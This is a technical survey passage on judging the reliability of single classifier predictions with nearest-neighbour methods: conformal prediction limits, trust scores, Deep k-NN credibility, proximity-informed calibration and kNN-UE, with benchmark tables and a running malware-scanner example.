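Without a value of $L$, no method can give a useful lower limit on reliability that holds at every single input. Suppose a method outputs a lower limit for $r(x)$ that is correct with 95% probability at each $x$, whatever the world is like. A ball around $x$ can be so small that it contains only one millionth of all inputs, in which case the chance that any of 10,000 anchors falls inside it is about 1%. Suppose also that two possible worlds differ only inside this ball, where the detector is right 95% of the time in the first world and always wrong in the second. In about 99% of cases the anchors are identical in both worlds, so the method must give the same output. The only correct lower limit at $x$ in the second world is 0, so the method must output 0 there at least 95% of the time. It must therefore also output 0 at least about 94% of the time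 in the first world, even though the detector is right 95% of the time inside the ball.

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proves a result of this kind for conformal prediction, a family of methods that output a set of labels in place of a single verdict. The basic version works as follows. Choose a nonconformity score $s(x, y)$, a number that says how unusual an input is for a given label, such as one minus the probability that the detector gives that label. Compute it for every anchor with its correct label. For a new input, try each possible label $y$ in turn and compute

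$$p_y = \frac{\#\{i : s(x_i, y_i) \ge s(x, y)\} + 1}{n + 1} .$$

The set contains each label $y$ for which $p_y$ is above $\epsilon$, say 0.05. If the anchors and the new input are exchangeable (their order carries no information), the set misses the correct label at most 5% of the time, whichever detector is used. If the set contains only one label, that label is the verdict, and if it contains both, the result is "don't know".

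The 5% is an average over inputs, so it has the same weakness as overall accuracy. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients but could be wrong for every patient under 25. Vovk shows that if we demand 95% at every input, whatever the data distribution, then each label must be in the set at least 95% of the time at almost every input that has no chance of recurring exactly. With two classes, the set must then contain both labels, which means "don't know", at least 90% of the time. Inputs that can recur exactly are an exception because we can use just the anchors identical to the new input. Reliability is also an average, of a right-or-wrong outcome given the input, and *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists several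 similar impossibility results about such conditional averages.

A natural compromise is to require prediction sets to be right 95% of the time in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population. Requiring 99.5% overall is enough to guarantee this, since even if all the errors fell in one such subgroup, they would amount to at most 5% of it. But prediction sets that are right 99.5% of the time tend to be very large, and Barber and colleagues prove that essentially nothing better is possible. This is because "every subgroup" includes contrived ones, such as a collection of scattered inputs that happen to get bad predictions.

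A stronger guarantee is possible when the subgroups are restricted to similar inputs, for instance all patients within some distance of a given one. A modified conformal method can then guarantee coverage on average over each sufficiently large ball, with a loss of efficiency that depends on how rich the family of balls is. Localised conformal prediction similarly gives anchors near the new input more weight when comparing scores, so the prediction set grows where the detector does badly nearby. Simple reweighting would break the guarantee, so these methods adjust the threshold to restore the overall 95%. This coverage still holds only on average, and a guarantee at the input itself requires assuming that reliability is smooth around it.

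A simpler option is to fix the groups in advance. One example is *label-conditional* validity, which gives a separate guarantee for each class. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists both among the ways to get partly around the impossibility. Fixing groups in advance also works for plain accuracy. The scanner was right on 48 of 100 packed programs, so a one-sided Hoeffding bound puts its accuracy on packed programs below about 0.60 with 95% confidence. This requires no assumption about smoothness or embeddings, but someone must have chosen packed programs as a group before looking at the results.

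## Benchmark tests of agreement with the neighbours' labels

Label agreement is easy to add to a finished detector because it doesn't require running the detector on the stored examples. In *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) proposed the *trust score*, a version that compares two distances instead of counting votes. Several later papers have reused it.

### How the trust score works

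1. For each class, measure how far every labelled example lies from its tenth nearest neighbour of the same class. Remove the share $\alpha$ of examples with the largest distances. The rest are the core of the class, $H_y$.
2. For a new input $x$ with verdict $f(x)$, find the distance to the nearest core example of the predicted class, and the distance to the nearest core example of any other class.
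3. Divide the second distance by the first:

$$\xi(x) = \frac{\min_{y \ne f(x)} d(x, H_y)}{d(x, H_{f(x)})} .$$

Suppose the malware scanner flags a file. The closest malicious example is 0.10 away and the closest harmless one is 0.45 away. Without step 1, the score would be $0.45/0.10 = 4.5$, which would look like strong support for the verdict. But the tenth nearest malicious neighbour of that malicious example is 0.80 from it, when 0.25 is typical, so step 1 removes the example. The next closest malicious example is 0.60 from the file, so the score drops to $0.45/0.60 = 0.75$. Any score below 1 means that a nearest-neighbour classifier using only the cores would have given a different verdict.

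The filter treats isolated examples as noise. If the removed file was in fact a rare kind of malware, the filter has discarded the most relevant example. Seldon's software documentation, *TrustScores*, describes an alternative filter that removes examples whose labels disagree with those around them. This seems better suited to wrong labels, though it can also delete a rare kind of file that sits among files of the other class.

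The score has no upper limit and isn't a probability. It also ignores absolute distance, so distances of 0.30 and 0.45 give the same score as 3.0 and 4.5. When an input is very far from all the examples, the two distances are nearly equal and the score is close to 1, as it is for an ordinary input halfway between two classes. Telling these cases apart also requires a distance score.

Jiang and colleagues take their labelled examples from the training data. This harms the trust score less than it would harm local accuracy, because the trust score doesn't use the detector's predictions on those examples. It can still make the detector look more reliable than it is if the distances are measured in one of the detector's inner layers, where training has pulled the training examples of each class closer together than new inputs of that class.

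### What the theorem covers

The trust score comes with a theorem that compares the detector with the best possible classifier $f^*$, the one that always picks the likelier label. It needs four main assumptions:

- The examples of each class lie mostly on a smooth surface of low dimension. A share of them may be strays, but this share must be smaller than $\alpha$.
- The density of examples changes at the edge of each core neither too abruptly nor too slowly.
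- Every class has a positive probability.
- Closeness is informative. If the distance from $x$ to the core of one class is less than $1-\gamma$ times its distance to the core of another, the first class is the likelier label at $x$.

Write $a$ for the distance to the true core of the predicted class, $b$ for the distance to the nearest other core, and $\epsilon$ for the largest error in locating the cores from the sample. Given enough examples, the following holds with high probability for all inputs and all detectors at once:

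$$\xi < 1-\gamma-\frac{\epsilon}{a+\epsilon}\Big(\frac{b}{a}+1\Big) \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \ne f^*(x),$$

$$\frac{1}{\xi} < 1-\gamma-\frac{\epsilon}{b+\epsilon}\Big(\frac{a}{b}+1\Big) \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = f^*(x).$$

With $\gamma = 0.2$ and perfectly located cores, a score below 0.8 means that the detector disagrees with the best classifier, and a score above 1.25 means that it agrees. Scores in between are inconclusive. The flagged file has a score of 0.75, with $a$ about 0.60 and $b$ about 0.45. If the cores are off by up to 0.05, the lower threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.67, so the file's score is inconclusive. If they are off by at most 0.01, the threshold is 0.77, so the score counts as a warning.

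The main appeal of the result is that the error $\epsilon$ depends on the dimension of the surface, not on the length of the embedding. The guaranteed error still shrinks slowly, though. On a five-dimensional surface it shrinks at best like $n^{-1/10}$, so halving it takes about a thousand times as many examples.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that closeness is informative. If it is, the theorem shows that a finite and somewhat noisy sample is enough to measure closeness. An embedding that doesn't capture packing can violate the assumption, and then a high score on a packed program doesn't guarantee that the classifier is right about it.

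A classifier can agree with the best classifier and still be wrong. Suppose that 60% of files just like the flagged one are malicious. The best classifier flags them all and is wrong 40% of the time, and so is any detector that agrees with it. Agreement implies a reliability of at least 0.5 with two classes, but with 100 classes the most likely label may have a probability of only 0.05. Jiang and colleagues describe the theorem as a way to recognise an unreasonable decision, not as a guarantee of predicting errors. Local accuracy is meant to estimate how often the classifier is right, and with enough neighbours it would be near 0.60 for files like the flagged one.

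*Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) describes a later use of the trust score that fits the theorem rather well. The method makes the coverage of conformal prediction sets more even by using the trust score as a stand-in for how far down the detector's ranking the correct label is likely to be. The label's actual rank can't be observed for a new input.

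### Where the gain over confidence shrinks

Jiang and colleagues first tested the trust score on five small public datasets, with a neural network, a random forest and a logistic regression on each. They repeatedly split each dataset in half, used one half as the trust score's examples, and ranked the inputs in the other half by score. They compared this ranking with rankings by the classifier's own confidence and by a ratio of distances to the closest and second closest class, which ignores the classifier's prediction. At any cut-off, the classifier was right more often on the inputs with the highest trust scores than on those ranked highest by either alternative, and wrong more often on the inputs with the lowest trust scores than on those ranked lowest by either alternative. They reported the results as curves, without a summary figure such as AUROC.

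The trust score's advantage over confidence shrank as the classifier improved. In a test on a small dataset of handwritten digits, the trust score stayed ahead at each stage of a neural network's training, but by less each time.

They then moved to larger image datasets, where distances between raw pixels mean little, so they measured distances in the last layers of each network. In one version, they compressed a layer to 20 dimensions.

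| Dataset | Classes | Network's accuracy | Errors among test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 99.07% | 93 |
| SVHN (house numbers in street photographs) | 10 | 95.45% | about 1,180 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 10 | 93.56% | 644 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 100 | 70.48% | 2,952 |

The error counts are calculated from the accuracies and the sizes of the test sets. Jiang and colleagues conclude that on high-dimensional data the trust score may be little or no better than the classifier's own confidence, and they call the CIFAR-100 outcome "essentially a negative result". The choice of layer used to compute the distances made little difference.

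High accuracy can't explain the trust score's failure on CIFAR-100, where the network misclassified almost a third of the images. One plausible cause is a shortage of training images, because CIFAR-100 has only 500 per class and CIFAR-10 has 5,000. Another is the choice of embedding. A network's last layers already group images by class, so the nearest class there will usually be the one the network predicted, and the trust score then repeats much of the information in the network's confidence. The negative result is also based on nearly 3,000 errors, whereas any result on MNIST is based on 93.

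*Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019) reports the same pattern, using Jiang and colleagues' code. It introduced ConfidNet, a second network that learns to predict the probability the classifier gives to the correct class, and compared it with the trust score and plain confidence. The trust score did worse as the datasets became more complex, possibly because distances carry less information in high dimensions. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022), a thesis with the same comparison, also reports that the trust score beat plain confidence on small datasets such as MNIST. Plain confidence already had an AUROC of 0.97 with a simple network on MNIST and 0.92 on CIFAR-10, which left little room for improvement.

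Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024) cited this comparison, from the ConfidNet paper, as their reason for leaving the nearest-neighbour approach out of a replication study, *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*. They considered only methods whose weaknesses earlier work had not exposed. But the ConfidNet paper was promoting a competing method, and it is weak evidence for rejecting a whole approach. Pinconschi and colleagues themselves found that published results in this area are hard to reproduce, and that methods are hard to compare because researchers compute the same metrics in different ways.

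### Skin lesions and the Super-TrustScore

*Super-TrustScore* (Naushad and Voiculescu, 2024) reports a more favourable result in dermatology, using a network trained to sort images of skin lesions into seven types, two of them cancerous. Images of different types overlap a lot in the network's embedding, so a single nearest example is often misleading. Naushad and Voiculescu therefore replaced each of the two distances in the trust score with a mean over the $k$ nearest examples, and chose $k$ between 1 and 20 on validation data.

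The Super-TrustScore adds this local score to a global one based on distances to whole classes. The global score is the distance to the nearest other class divided by the distance to the predicted class. Both are Mahalanobis distances, which measure how far an input lies from the centre of a class relative to how widely the class spreads in that direction. Before the local and global scores are added, each is rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the validation data.

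The training images and 1,512 of the test images came from one collection of images from Austria and Australia. There were two other test sets, one from a hospital in Barcelona and one from smartphones in Brazil. The network classified 77% of the images correctly in the first test set, 52% in the Barcelona set and 39% in the Brazilian set. In the table, "area" means the area under the risk-coverage curve, multiplied by 1,000, and lower is better for all figures.

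| Score | Area, same source | Risk at 50% coverage, same source | Area, Barcelona | Area, Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 72.8 | 4.4% | 384 | 521 |
| Ensemble of four networks | 64.6 | 3.0% | 340 | 479 |
| ConfidNet | 60.5 | 3.2% | 357 | 542 |
| Trust score | 61.2 | 3.1% | 358 | 486 |
| Mahalanobis distance alone | 100.8 | 9.2% | 338 | 482 |
| Local score ($k$ neighbours) | 54.3 | 2.2% | 352 | 475 |
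| Global score | 58.3 | 2.3% | 285 | 489 |
| Super-TrustScore | 50.5 | 1.9% | 283 | 454 |

On images from the same source, the original trust score reduced the area by 16% compared with confidence and nearly matched ConfidNet, which is much better than its reputation suggests. Using several neighbours reduced the area further. Naushad and Voiculescu report that the Super-TrustScore improved on confidence by 36%, but they appear to have divided the difference by the average of the two areas. Dividing by the area for confidence gives a reduction of 31%.

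A few confident errors can dominate the area, as Traub and colleagues pointed out, but the risk at half coverage supports the same conclusion. The differences are small in absolute terms. The 756 images accepted at half coverage included about 33 errors when selected by confidence, 23 by the trust score and 14 by the Super-TrustScore. These counts are averages over five training runs, all tested on the same images, so establishing the size of the gain would require tests on other collections.

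The task also suited the method because the network was wrong on nearly a quarter of the images, which left many errors to correct. A broader medical benchmark was less encouraging. In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt and Glocker (2022) compared nine widely used scores on six imaging datasets. None of the advanced scores consistently beat plain confidence on inputs from the same source as the training data. Jaeger and colleagues' large comparison reached much the same conclusion.

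Work since then points in both directions. Some image classifiers work by matching pictures to written descriptions, and *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) added a measure of similarity between images to the confidence of such models. On datasets with closely related categories this raised AUROC by an average of 4.8% relative to the strongest alternative. The best version measured similarity with DINOv2, a separate vision model, which fits the idea that neighbours help most when their embedding carries information the detector lacks. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), on the other hand, adding a distance from the classifier's features to two measures of confidence lowered AUROC from 0.923 to 0.881 on images in ten classes. (Both results concern combinations with confidence, which have a literature of their own.)

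So the trust score is worth trying on tables of measurements with few columns, as Seldon's documentation also recommends. For images and text, it is worth using only if it beats the classifier's own confidence on the task at hand. The score should preferably use several neighbours and an embedding from another model.

### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors and its credibility value

The trust score uses a single embedding, whereas *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) looks up neighbours at every layer of a neural network. Papernot and McDaniel reason that a misclassified image starts among examples of its correct class and ends among examples of a wrong one, so its neighbours must change between layers. If most neighbours in the early layers have a different label from those in the late layers, the classification is probably wrong.

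The procedure goes as follows:

1. Run the new input through the network. At each layer, find the $k$ training examples whose representations are most similar to that of the input, and note their labels.
2. For each possible label $j$, count the neighbours across all layers whose label is not $j$. This count is the nonconformity score $s(x, j)$.
3. Turn each count into a share $p_j$, much as in conformal prediction, by comparing it with the counts for the correct labels in a calibration set that played no part in training.
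4. Return the label with the largest $p_j$ as the verdict. The value of that $p_j$ is the verdict's *credibility*.

Suppose a network has four layers, $k$ is 75, and the calibration set has 750 files. A new file has 300 neighbours across the four layers, 270 of them malicious and 30 harmless. The count against "malicious" is therefore 30, and 90 of the 750 calibration files have a count at least that high, so $p$ is 0.12. The count against "harmless" is 270, which only three calibration files reach, so $p$ is 0.004. The verdict is "malicious" with a credibility of 0.12.

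The credibility is only 0.12, although 90% of the neighbours agree with the verdict, because credibility ranks this file against the calibration files. On most of those, more than 90% of the neighbours agree. The 0.12 is not the probability that the verdict is right. Papernot and McDaniel also define a "confidence", equal to one minus the second largest $p_j$, which here is 0.996. It measures how poorly the runner-up label fits and is not the network's output probability.

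They tested the method on MNIST, SVHN and a 43-class set of traffic signs, with $k = 75$ and calibration sets of 750 or 850 images taken from the test data. Replacing the network's predictions with the method's hardly changed accuracy, which went from 99.2% to 99.1% on MNIST, from 90.6% to 90.9% on SVHN and from 93.4% to 93.6% on the traffic signs.

For each dataset, Papernot and McDaniel drew a reliability diagram, which groups test images by their score and plots the share of correct predictions in each group. If a score matches the probability of being right, the groups lie along the diagonal. The network's ordinary confidence came closer to the diagonal than credibility did. Papernot and McDaniel point out that this confidence was above 0.8 for almost every image, while credibility covered the whole range on SVHN, the dataset with the most errors. They see the wider range as an advantage,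 chiefly because they want low values for unfamiliar inputs and for inputs altered to deceive the network, though attackers later adapted to the method.

However, the diagonal is the wrong standard for credibility. If new inputs come from the same source as the calibration set and few counts are tied, about a tenth of them will have a credibility below 0.1, even if the detector is right every time. The spread of values is therefore partly a product of the method, and isn't evidence that the method has found the difficult images. A test of reliability should check whether wrong verdicts have lower credibility than right ones, and whether credibility separates them better than confidence does. The diagrams don't settle that comparison. To get a probability from credibility, one can group a fresh set of labelled inputs by credibility and look up the accuracy in each group.

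Papernot and McDaniel also searched the test sets for images on which the method disagreed with the recorded label but had high credibility. Some were plainly mislabelled, such as an MNIST image of a 4 with the label 9 and an SVHN image of a 5 with the label 1. Others were ambiguous. One digit looked like a 5 that the writer had corrected to a 0, and two house-number images had the label of a digit cut off at the left edge instead of the one in the centre. They found no mislabelled traffic signs.

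Mislabelled images like these affect every test in this area, because they count as errors when the detector was in fact right. At 99.1% accuracy on MNIST, there are only about 83 errors among the 9,250 images outside the calibration set. A handful of wrong labels among these can count against scores that correctly rated the verdict as reliable. The search was not compared with another method, so simply listing the network's most confident "errors" might have found the same images.

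### Doctors looking at the neighbours

Papernot and McDaniel also suggest that people look at the neighbours. In their example, a well-known image classifier labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". The ten nearest training images in that class showed seven black and three white basketball players, often with a ball in the air. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped out the football, the label changed to "racket" and the neighbours were white tennis players, mostly dressed in white on a green lawn. The ball had apparently contributed to the first label, alongside any bias about skin colour. But all the neighbours came from the predicted class, so they could suggest why the classifier predicted it but not whether examples of other classes were closer.

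*Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) tested whether neighbours help people decide when to trust a classifier. Eleven physicians and three final-year medical students sorted single heartbeats from electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, into a normal class and three classes of rhythm disturbance. They saw a neural network's prediction for each beat.

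The network was right on 98.3% of its test set, but its accuracy varied widely by class. It was right on 99.6% of normal beats, which made up 89% of the data. On two of the abnormal classes, which together made up 3.5% of the data, it was right only about 70% of the time.

Each participant worked with three displays. The first showed the predicted class, its probability, and the parts of the signal that had most influenced the prediction. The second showed the labels of the 50 nearest training examples, with their signals overlaid to show how similar they were. A main purpose of this display was to let doctors reject a neighbour as irrelevant. The third added tools for stretching or shrinking the signal to see how the neighbours changed. Participants saw 12 beats with each display, and the classifier's prediction was wrong for four of the 12.

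| Verdict | Agreement: probability and highlights | Agreement: neighbours | Agreement: neighbours and editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| Wrong | 73% | 48% | 50% |

When shown probabilities and highlights, participants accepted the network's wrong predictions slightly more often than its right ones. Half of them at some point leaned towards the correct answer, then persuaded themselves to agree with the network instead. When shown neighbours, they accepted wrong predictions much less often and right ones at least as often. The editing tools didn't improve these rates further.

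The drop from 73% to 48% is large, but the estimate is imprecise. If the two conditions are treated as separate groups, the reported standard deviations give a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 45 percentage points. The drop in agreement also doesn't imply an equal rise in accuracy, because participants who stopped agreeing with a wrong verdict often asked for more information about the patient instead of naming the correct class. That may well be the right response in a clinic, though it takes time.

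How participants used the neighbours may be more informative than the percentages. The verdict in the neighbour displays was the most common label among the 50 neighbours, so a count of the labels could never contradict it. Participants looked at how divided the labels were and how much the signals varied, and judged whether that variation was normal for that kind of heartbeat. In one case most neighbours were normal, but a participant noticed that the abnormal ones looked more like the new beat because they also lacked a small wave that precedes a normal beat. The participant correctly overruled the majority. A count of labels can't do this because it gives a superficially similar neighbour the same weight as one that shares the medically important feature.

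The neighbours also sometimes confused people. Some beats looked almost identical but had different labels, because the original annotators had seen the surrounding beats, which were not part of the network's input. Rare classes had few good matches, so the list filled up with beats that didn't look similar. Participants found these lists puzzling and didn't realise that the training data might contain too few examples of that class until the researchers explained it afterwards.

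The researchers recruited participants through their own networks and showed them isolated beats, whereas doctors normally read a strip of beats from several electrodes. The classifier was wrong about a third of the beats shown, compared with 1.7% of those in the test set. People who see an error only once in 60 beats may stop checking the neighbours.

### Tests on inputs from the same source

Apart from the images from Barcelona and Brazil, nearly all of the evidence above comes from splitting one dataset into parts. This is a fair test of whether neighbours add anything to confidence when new inputs resemble the old ones. It needs no new labels, and it gives a usable estimate for a detector whose inputs keep coming from the same source. Pinconschi and colleagues note that methods of this kind, which learn from the training data when to trust a classifier, apply mainly to such inputs.

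The way the data are split affects the test result. If a collection contains several photographs of the same mole, or many heartbeats from the same patient, a random split puts near-copies on both sides. The nearest neighbour of a test input may then be another picture of the same mole, with the same label, which makes label agreement look more informative than it would be for a new patient. Keeping all of a patient's data on one side of the split prevents this.

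A ranking of methods on images from one source may not hold on images from another. In the skin-lesion experiment, Mahalanobis distance alone was by far the worst score on images from the original collection, with twice the risk of plain confidence at half coverage. On the Barcelona images, it had a smaller area than confidence, the ensemble, ConfidNet and the original trust score. The Super-TrustScore had the smallest area on all three sets, but on the smartphone images from Brazil, 48% of the verdicts it ranked in the top half were wrong.

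## Benchmark tests that combine neighbours with the classifier's own confidence

The trust score doesn't use the classifier's own confidence, although on images that confidence is hard to improve on as a guide to whether the classifier is right. Combining the two helps only if the neighbours help distinguish which predictions with the same confidence are more likely to be right.

### Unequal accuracy at equal confidence

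Xiong, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks*, checked this on 504 publicly available networks that sort photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 kinds of object. They define the *proximity* of an input as

$$D(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} d_i\Big),$$

where $d_1, \dots, d_K$ are the distances to its ten nearest neighbours in a held-out validation set, measured in the network's last layer before the output. Proximity is near 1 in crowded regions and near 0 in sparse ones. It uses no labels, so it is a distance score turned upside down.

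To compare accuracy at equal confidence, they proceeded as follows:

1. Divide the images into five equal groups by proximity and keep the highest and the lowest.
2. Draw 10,000 images from the high group and pair each with an image of similar confidence from the low group. Then do the same in the other direction. Drop pairs whose confidences differ by more than 0.05.
3. Subtract the accuracy on the low-proximity images from the accuracy on the high-proximity ones.

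The result would be about zero if proximity added no information beyond confidence. The difference was statistically significant for over 80% of the networks (72% after correcting for multiple tests), and the networks were generally right less often on images in sparse regions than on their confidence-matched partners. Xiong and colleagues call this *proximity bias*. With so many images, a gap of about one percentage point is enough for significance, so these percentages show that the bias is common but give little indication of its size.

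More accurate networks tended to have more of it. Temperature scaling, a popular correction that divides all of a network's raw scores by one fitted number, hardly changed it, which is unsurprising because the correction doesn't depend on where an input lies.

One likely cause is overfitting. Accuracy was higher on training data than on validation data by 31.67 percentage points for low-proximity images and 0.6 points for high-proximity images. The networks were less confident in sparse regions, but their confidence fell more slowly than their accuracy.

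Ordinary calibration error can miss this completely, as it does for a scanner that reports 0.90 on every file. Xiong and colleagues therefore also group inputs by proximity:

$$\text{PIECE} = E\Big[\,\big|P(f(X)=Y \mid p, D) - p\big|\,\Big],$$

where $p$ is the confidence. For that scanner it would be about 0.084 if the three kinds of file had three different proximities. But if packed programs formed a dense cluster of their own, as crowded as the ordinary programs, proximity couldn't tell the two apart and much of the error would stay hidden.

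In practice the measure divides the test images into 15 groups by confidence, then splits each group into ten by proximity. With 25,000 test images, each of these smaller groups has about 167, and a perfectly calibrated network with 90% accuracy in every group would score about 0.019 by chance. The figures are therefore better for comparing methods than for judging how far a method is from perfect calibration.

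### Correcting confidence for proximity

Xiong and colleagues' correction, ProCal, estimates the probability of being right from two numbers, confidence and proximity. This avoids estimating anything in the high-dimensional embedding itself. One version takes smoothed densities $g_{\text{right}}$ and $g_{\text{wrong}}$ of the pair $(p, D)$ among right and wrong validation verdicts and applies Bayes' rule:

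$$P(\text{right} \mid p, D) = \frac{g_{\text{right}}(p,D)}{g_{\text{right}}(p,D) + g_{\text{wrong}}(p,D)\cdot \frac{n_{\text{wrong}}}{n_{\text{right}}}} .$$

Suppose a file has a confidence of 0.97 and low proximity, and this combination has density 0.4 among right verdicts and 1.8 among wrong ones. The scanner had 900 right verdicts and 100 wrong ones, so the corrected estimate of the probability that this verdict is right is $0.4/(0.4 + 1.8/9) \approx 0.67$.

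The other version is for scores that take only a few values. It sorts validation inputs into cells by confidence and proximity, then shifts each score by a fraction $\lambda$ of the gap between the cell's accuracy and its mean confidence. With the default $\lambda = 0.5$, a score of 0.97 in a cell with accuracy 0.80 and mean confidence 0.96 becomes $0.97 + 0.5(0.80 - 0.96) = 0.89$. For two classes, the full shift ($\lambda = 1$) provably lowers the Brier score by the average squared gap once there is enough data. By the same algebra, $\lambda = 0.5$ achieves three quarters of that reduction, and it is less sensitive to noise in small cells.

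The tests added ProCal to several existing corrections. The errors below are in percentage points. Multi-isotonic regression fits a rising step function that maps scores to accuracy.

| Data | Starting score | Calibration error | With ProCal | PIECE | With ProCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (species photographs) | Confidence | 4.85 | 0.78 | 4.91 | 1.51 |
| iNaturalist | Temperature scaling | 2.03 | 0.70 | 2.34 | 1.43 |
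| iNaturalist | Multi-isotonic regression | 1.05 | 0.98 | 1.63 | 1.64 |
| Yahoo questions by topic | Confidence | 4.56 | 0.51 | 4.73 | 1.32 |
| Yahoo questions by topic | Temperature scaling | 0.50 | 0.42 | 2.22 | 1.34 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | Temperature scaling | 7.60 | 2.38 | 7.95 | 3.27 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Multi-isotonic regression | 0.28 | 1.22 | 4.24 | 2.73 |

The rows that start from raw confidence overstate how much the neighbours help. On the Yahoo questions, temperature scaling removed nearly all of the ordinary calibration error without using neighbours. A fairer comparison is temperature scaling with and without ProCal, where adding ProCal lowered PIECE from 2.22 to 1.34. The gains over the strongest existing corrections are small and sometimes absent. For one transformer on ImageNet, adding ProCal to histogram binning (which replaces each score with the accuracy of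 its group) made both measures worse.

All of these measures concern calibration, so they don't show whether ProCal is better than confidence at ranking right verdicts above wrong ones. ProCal adds only 2% to 12% to the time per image, and it worked best with 10 to 50 neighbours.

### Missing data or mixed labels

*Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions* (Shahbazi and Asudeh, 2022) separates two reasons for doubt. An input may have no similar examples in the data, or it may have many similar examples with different labels. Proximity covers only the first. The paper's method finds the $k$ nearest examples and converts the radius that contains them into a probability that the data don't represent the input. It also converts the disagreement among their labels into a probability that the neighbourhood is uncertain. The method learns both conversions from the dataset, then combines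 the two probabilities into a strong and a weak *distrust measure*.

Warning only when both problems are present is much stricter than warning when either is. If the two probabilities are 0.3 and 0.6 and the problems are independent, there is an 18% chance that both are present and a 72% chance that at least one is. A rule that requires both will miss an input that has no comparable examples but whose distant neighbours happen to agree.

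Keeping the components separate also shows the reason for the warning. Shahbazi and Asudeh give the example of a judge who has a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend. If the judge ignores the prediction, they may have to justify that, and can point out that the data contain too few people like the defendant. If the problem is instead that similar cases have different labels, collecting more of them probably won't help much, but recording more facts about each case might.

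These measures don't depend on the classifier, so a data publisher can attach them to a dataset before anyone has trained a model on it. Shahbazi and Asudeh report that several kinds of model consistently performed worse where distrust was higher, on tables, text and images. But two classifiers that give opposite verdicts on the same input get the same distrust score, even though one of them must be wrong. If all ten neighbours of a file are malicious and very close, both components of the score are low, even if the scanner has just cleared the file. The measures can show where classifiers in general will perform poorly, but judging a particular verdict requires comparing it with the neighbours' labels.

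### Scaling confidence by distance and labels

kNN-UE makes that comparison. Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Efficient Nearest Neighbor based Uncertainty Estimation for Natural Language Processing Tasks*, designed it for language classifiers. Such a classifier computes a raw score $z_i$ for each label and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total. kNN-UE first multiplies all the scores by a weight $W$:

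$$p_i = \frac{e^{W z_i}}{\sum_j e^{W z_j}}, \qquad W = \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-d_k/\tau} + \lambda\Big(\frac{S}{K} + b\Big).$$

Here $S$ is the number of neighbours whose label matches the verdict, so $S/K$ is label agreement. The neighbours come from the training data, while $\alpha$, $\tau$, $\lambda$ and $b$ are fitted on validation data. Because the classifier has not trained on the validation data, the fitted weights can partly correct for neighbours that look too favourable.

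If a scanner's raw score for "malicious" is 3 higher than its score for "harmless", its ordinary confidence is 0.95. In this example, all ten neighbours lie at distance 0.5, with $\alpha = \lambda = 0.5$, $\tau = 1$ and $b = 0.1$. If nine neighbours are malicious, $W$ is 0.80 and the confidence becomes 0.92. If only two are malicious, $W$ is 0.45 and the confidence becomes 0.80. As long as $W$ is positive, the scanner's verdict keeps the highest probability, so with two classes the estimate can't fall below 0.5. Local accuracy can fall below 0.5, as it should for the packed programs.

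Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method with 32 neighbours on three tasks: judging whether a review is favourable, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and finding names in text. For each task, they trained on one source and tested on that source and others. They also tested a variant that used only the distances. In the table, excess area is the area under the risk-coverage curve beyond the minimum possible at the same accuracy. Lower is better throughout.

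| Test data | Calibration error: confidence | Distances | Distances and labels | Excess area: confidence | Distances | Distances and labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (same source) | 4.42 | 1.33 | 0.95 | 10.6 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Restaurant reviews | 4.69 | 2.23 | 1.45 | 11.8 | 11.0 | 9.9 |
| Sentence pairs (same source) | 8.36 | 1.28 | 1.41 | 31.3 | 30.2 | 23.8 |
| Sentence pairs (other source) | 9.77 | 2.12 | 1.80 | 37.6 | 37.3 | 35.0 |
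| Names, broadcast news (same source) | 7.79 | 3.37 | 1.78 | 21.9 | 17.6 | 20.1 |
| Names, newswire | 17.05 | 8.78 | 7.50 | 81.5 | 70.1 | 74.3 |
| Names, telephone calls | 21.20 | 14.61 | 14.15 | 76.1 | 65.4 | 71.8 |

Distances alone account for most of the improvement in calibration. On the first two tasks, the neighbours' labels contribute most of the improvement in excess area, especially for sentence pairs from the same source. This fits the idea that distance indicates how far to trust the classifier in a region, while label agreement indicates whether a particular prediction is right. For names, however, the labels made the excess area worse in all three sources. Hashimoto and colleagues suspect that the cause is the uneven distribution of labels or the large number of classes.

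Hashimoto and colleagues also report AUROC for the first two tasks, because a few confident errors distort it less than they distort the area. AUROC changed by at most 0.3 points, and in one case it got worse.

For classifiers trained on film reviews and tested on restaurant reviews, the label term reduced average confidence from 0.82 to 0.72 on wrong verdicts, and only from 0.95 to 0.93 on right ones. Confidence should fall more on wrong verdicts, as it did here, but an average of 0.72 is still high for verdicts that are all wrong.

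In a side experiment, Hashimoto and colleagues combined three approximations to speed up the neighbour search. On broadcast news, the faster search returned only 0.02% of the true nearest neighbours, but the calibration error rose only from 1.78 to 2.14 and the excess area stayed the same. Examples from roughly the right region therefore seem to work nearly as well as the closest ones, at least on average. On newswire, however, the worst calibration gap in any group of inputs grew from 16.5 to 24.0 points.

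### Learning how much weight to give the neighbours

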